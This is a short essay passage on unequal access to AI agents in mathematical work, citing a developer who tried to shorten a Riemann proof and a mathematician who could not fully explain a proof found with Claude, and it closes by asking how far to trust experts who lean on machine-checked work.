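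The division between a few enhanced people and everyone else could arise without genetic enhancement, because access to AI tools is already unequal. ITHome quotes an independent developer who was trying to shorten the Riemann proof with a single AI agent and a $100 subscription. He said he had rewritten about 70% of it, in 35,000 lines, when Sernau's team published its version. He complained that Anthropic's engineers had far larger allowances and could run many agents at once. His figures are self-reported, and a faster tool does not guarantee that its user understands the result. But his account suggests that someone with modest resources can be days, rather than a generation, behind a leading laboratory on such a task.

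Even the best tools do not guarantee understanding. Alpöge was an exceptional mathematician with privileged access to Claude, and he still could not explain all of the proof they had found together. Anyone who relied on him for an explanation would have relied partly on Claude and the programs that checked its work. Before trusting such an expert, people should ask which parts the expert can explain and which parts only a machine has checked.
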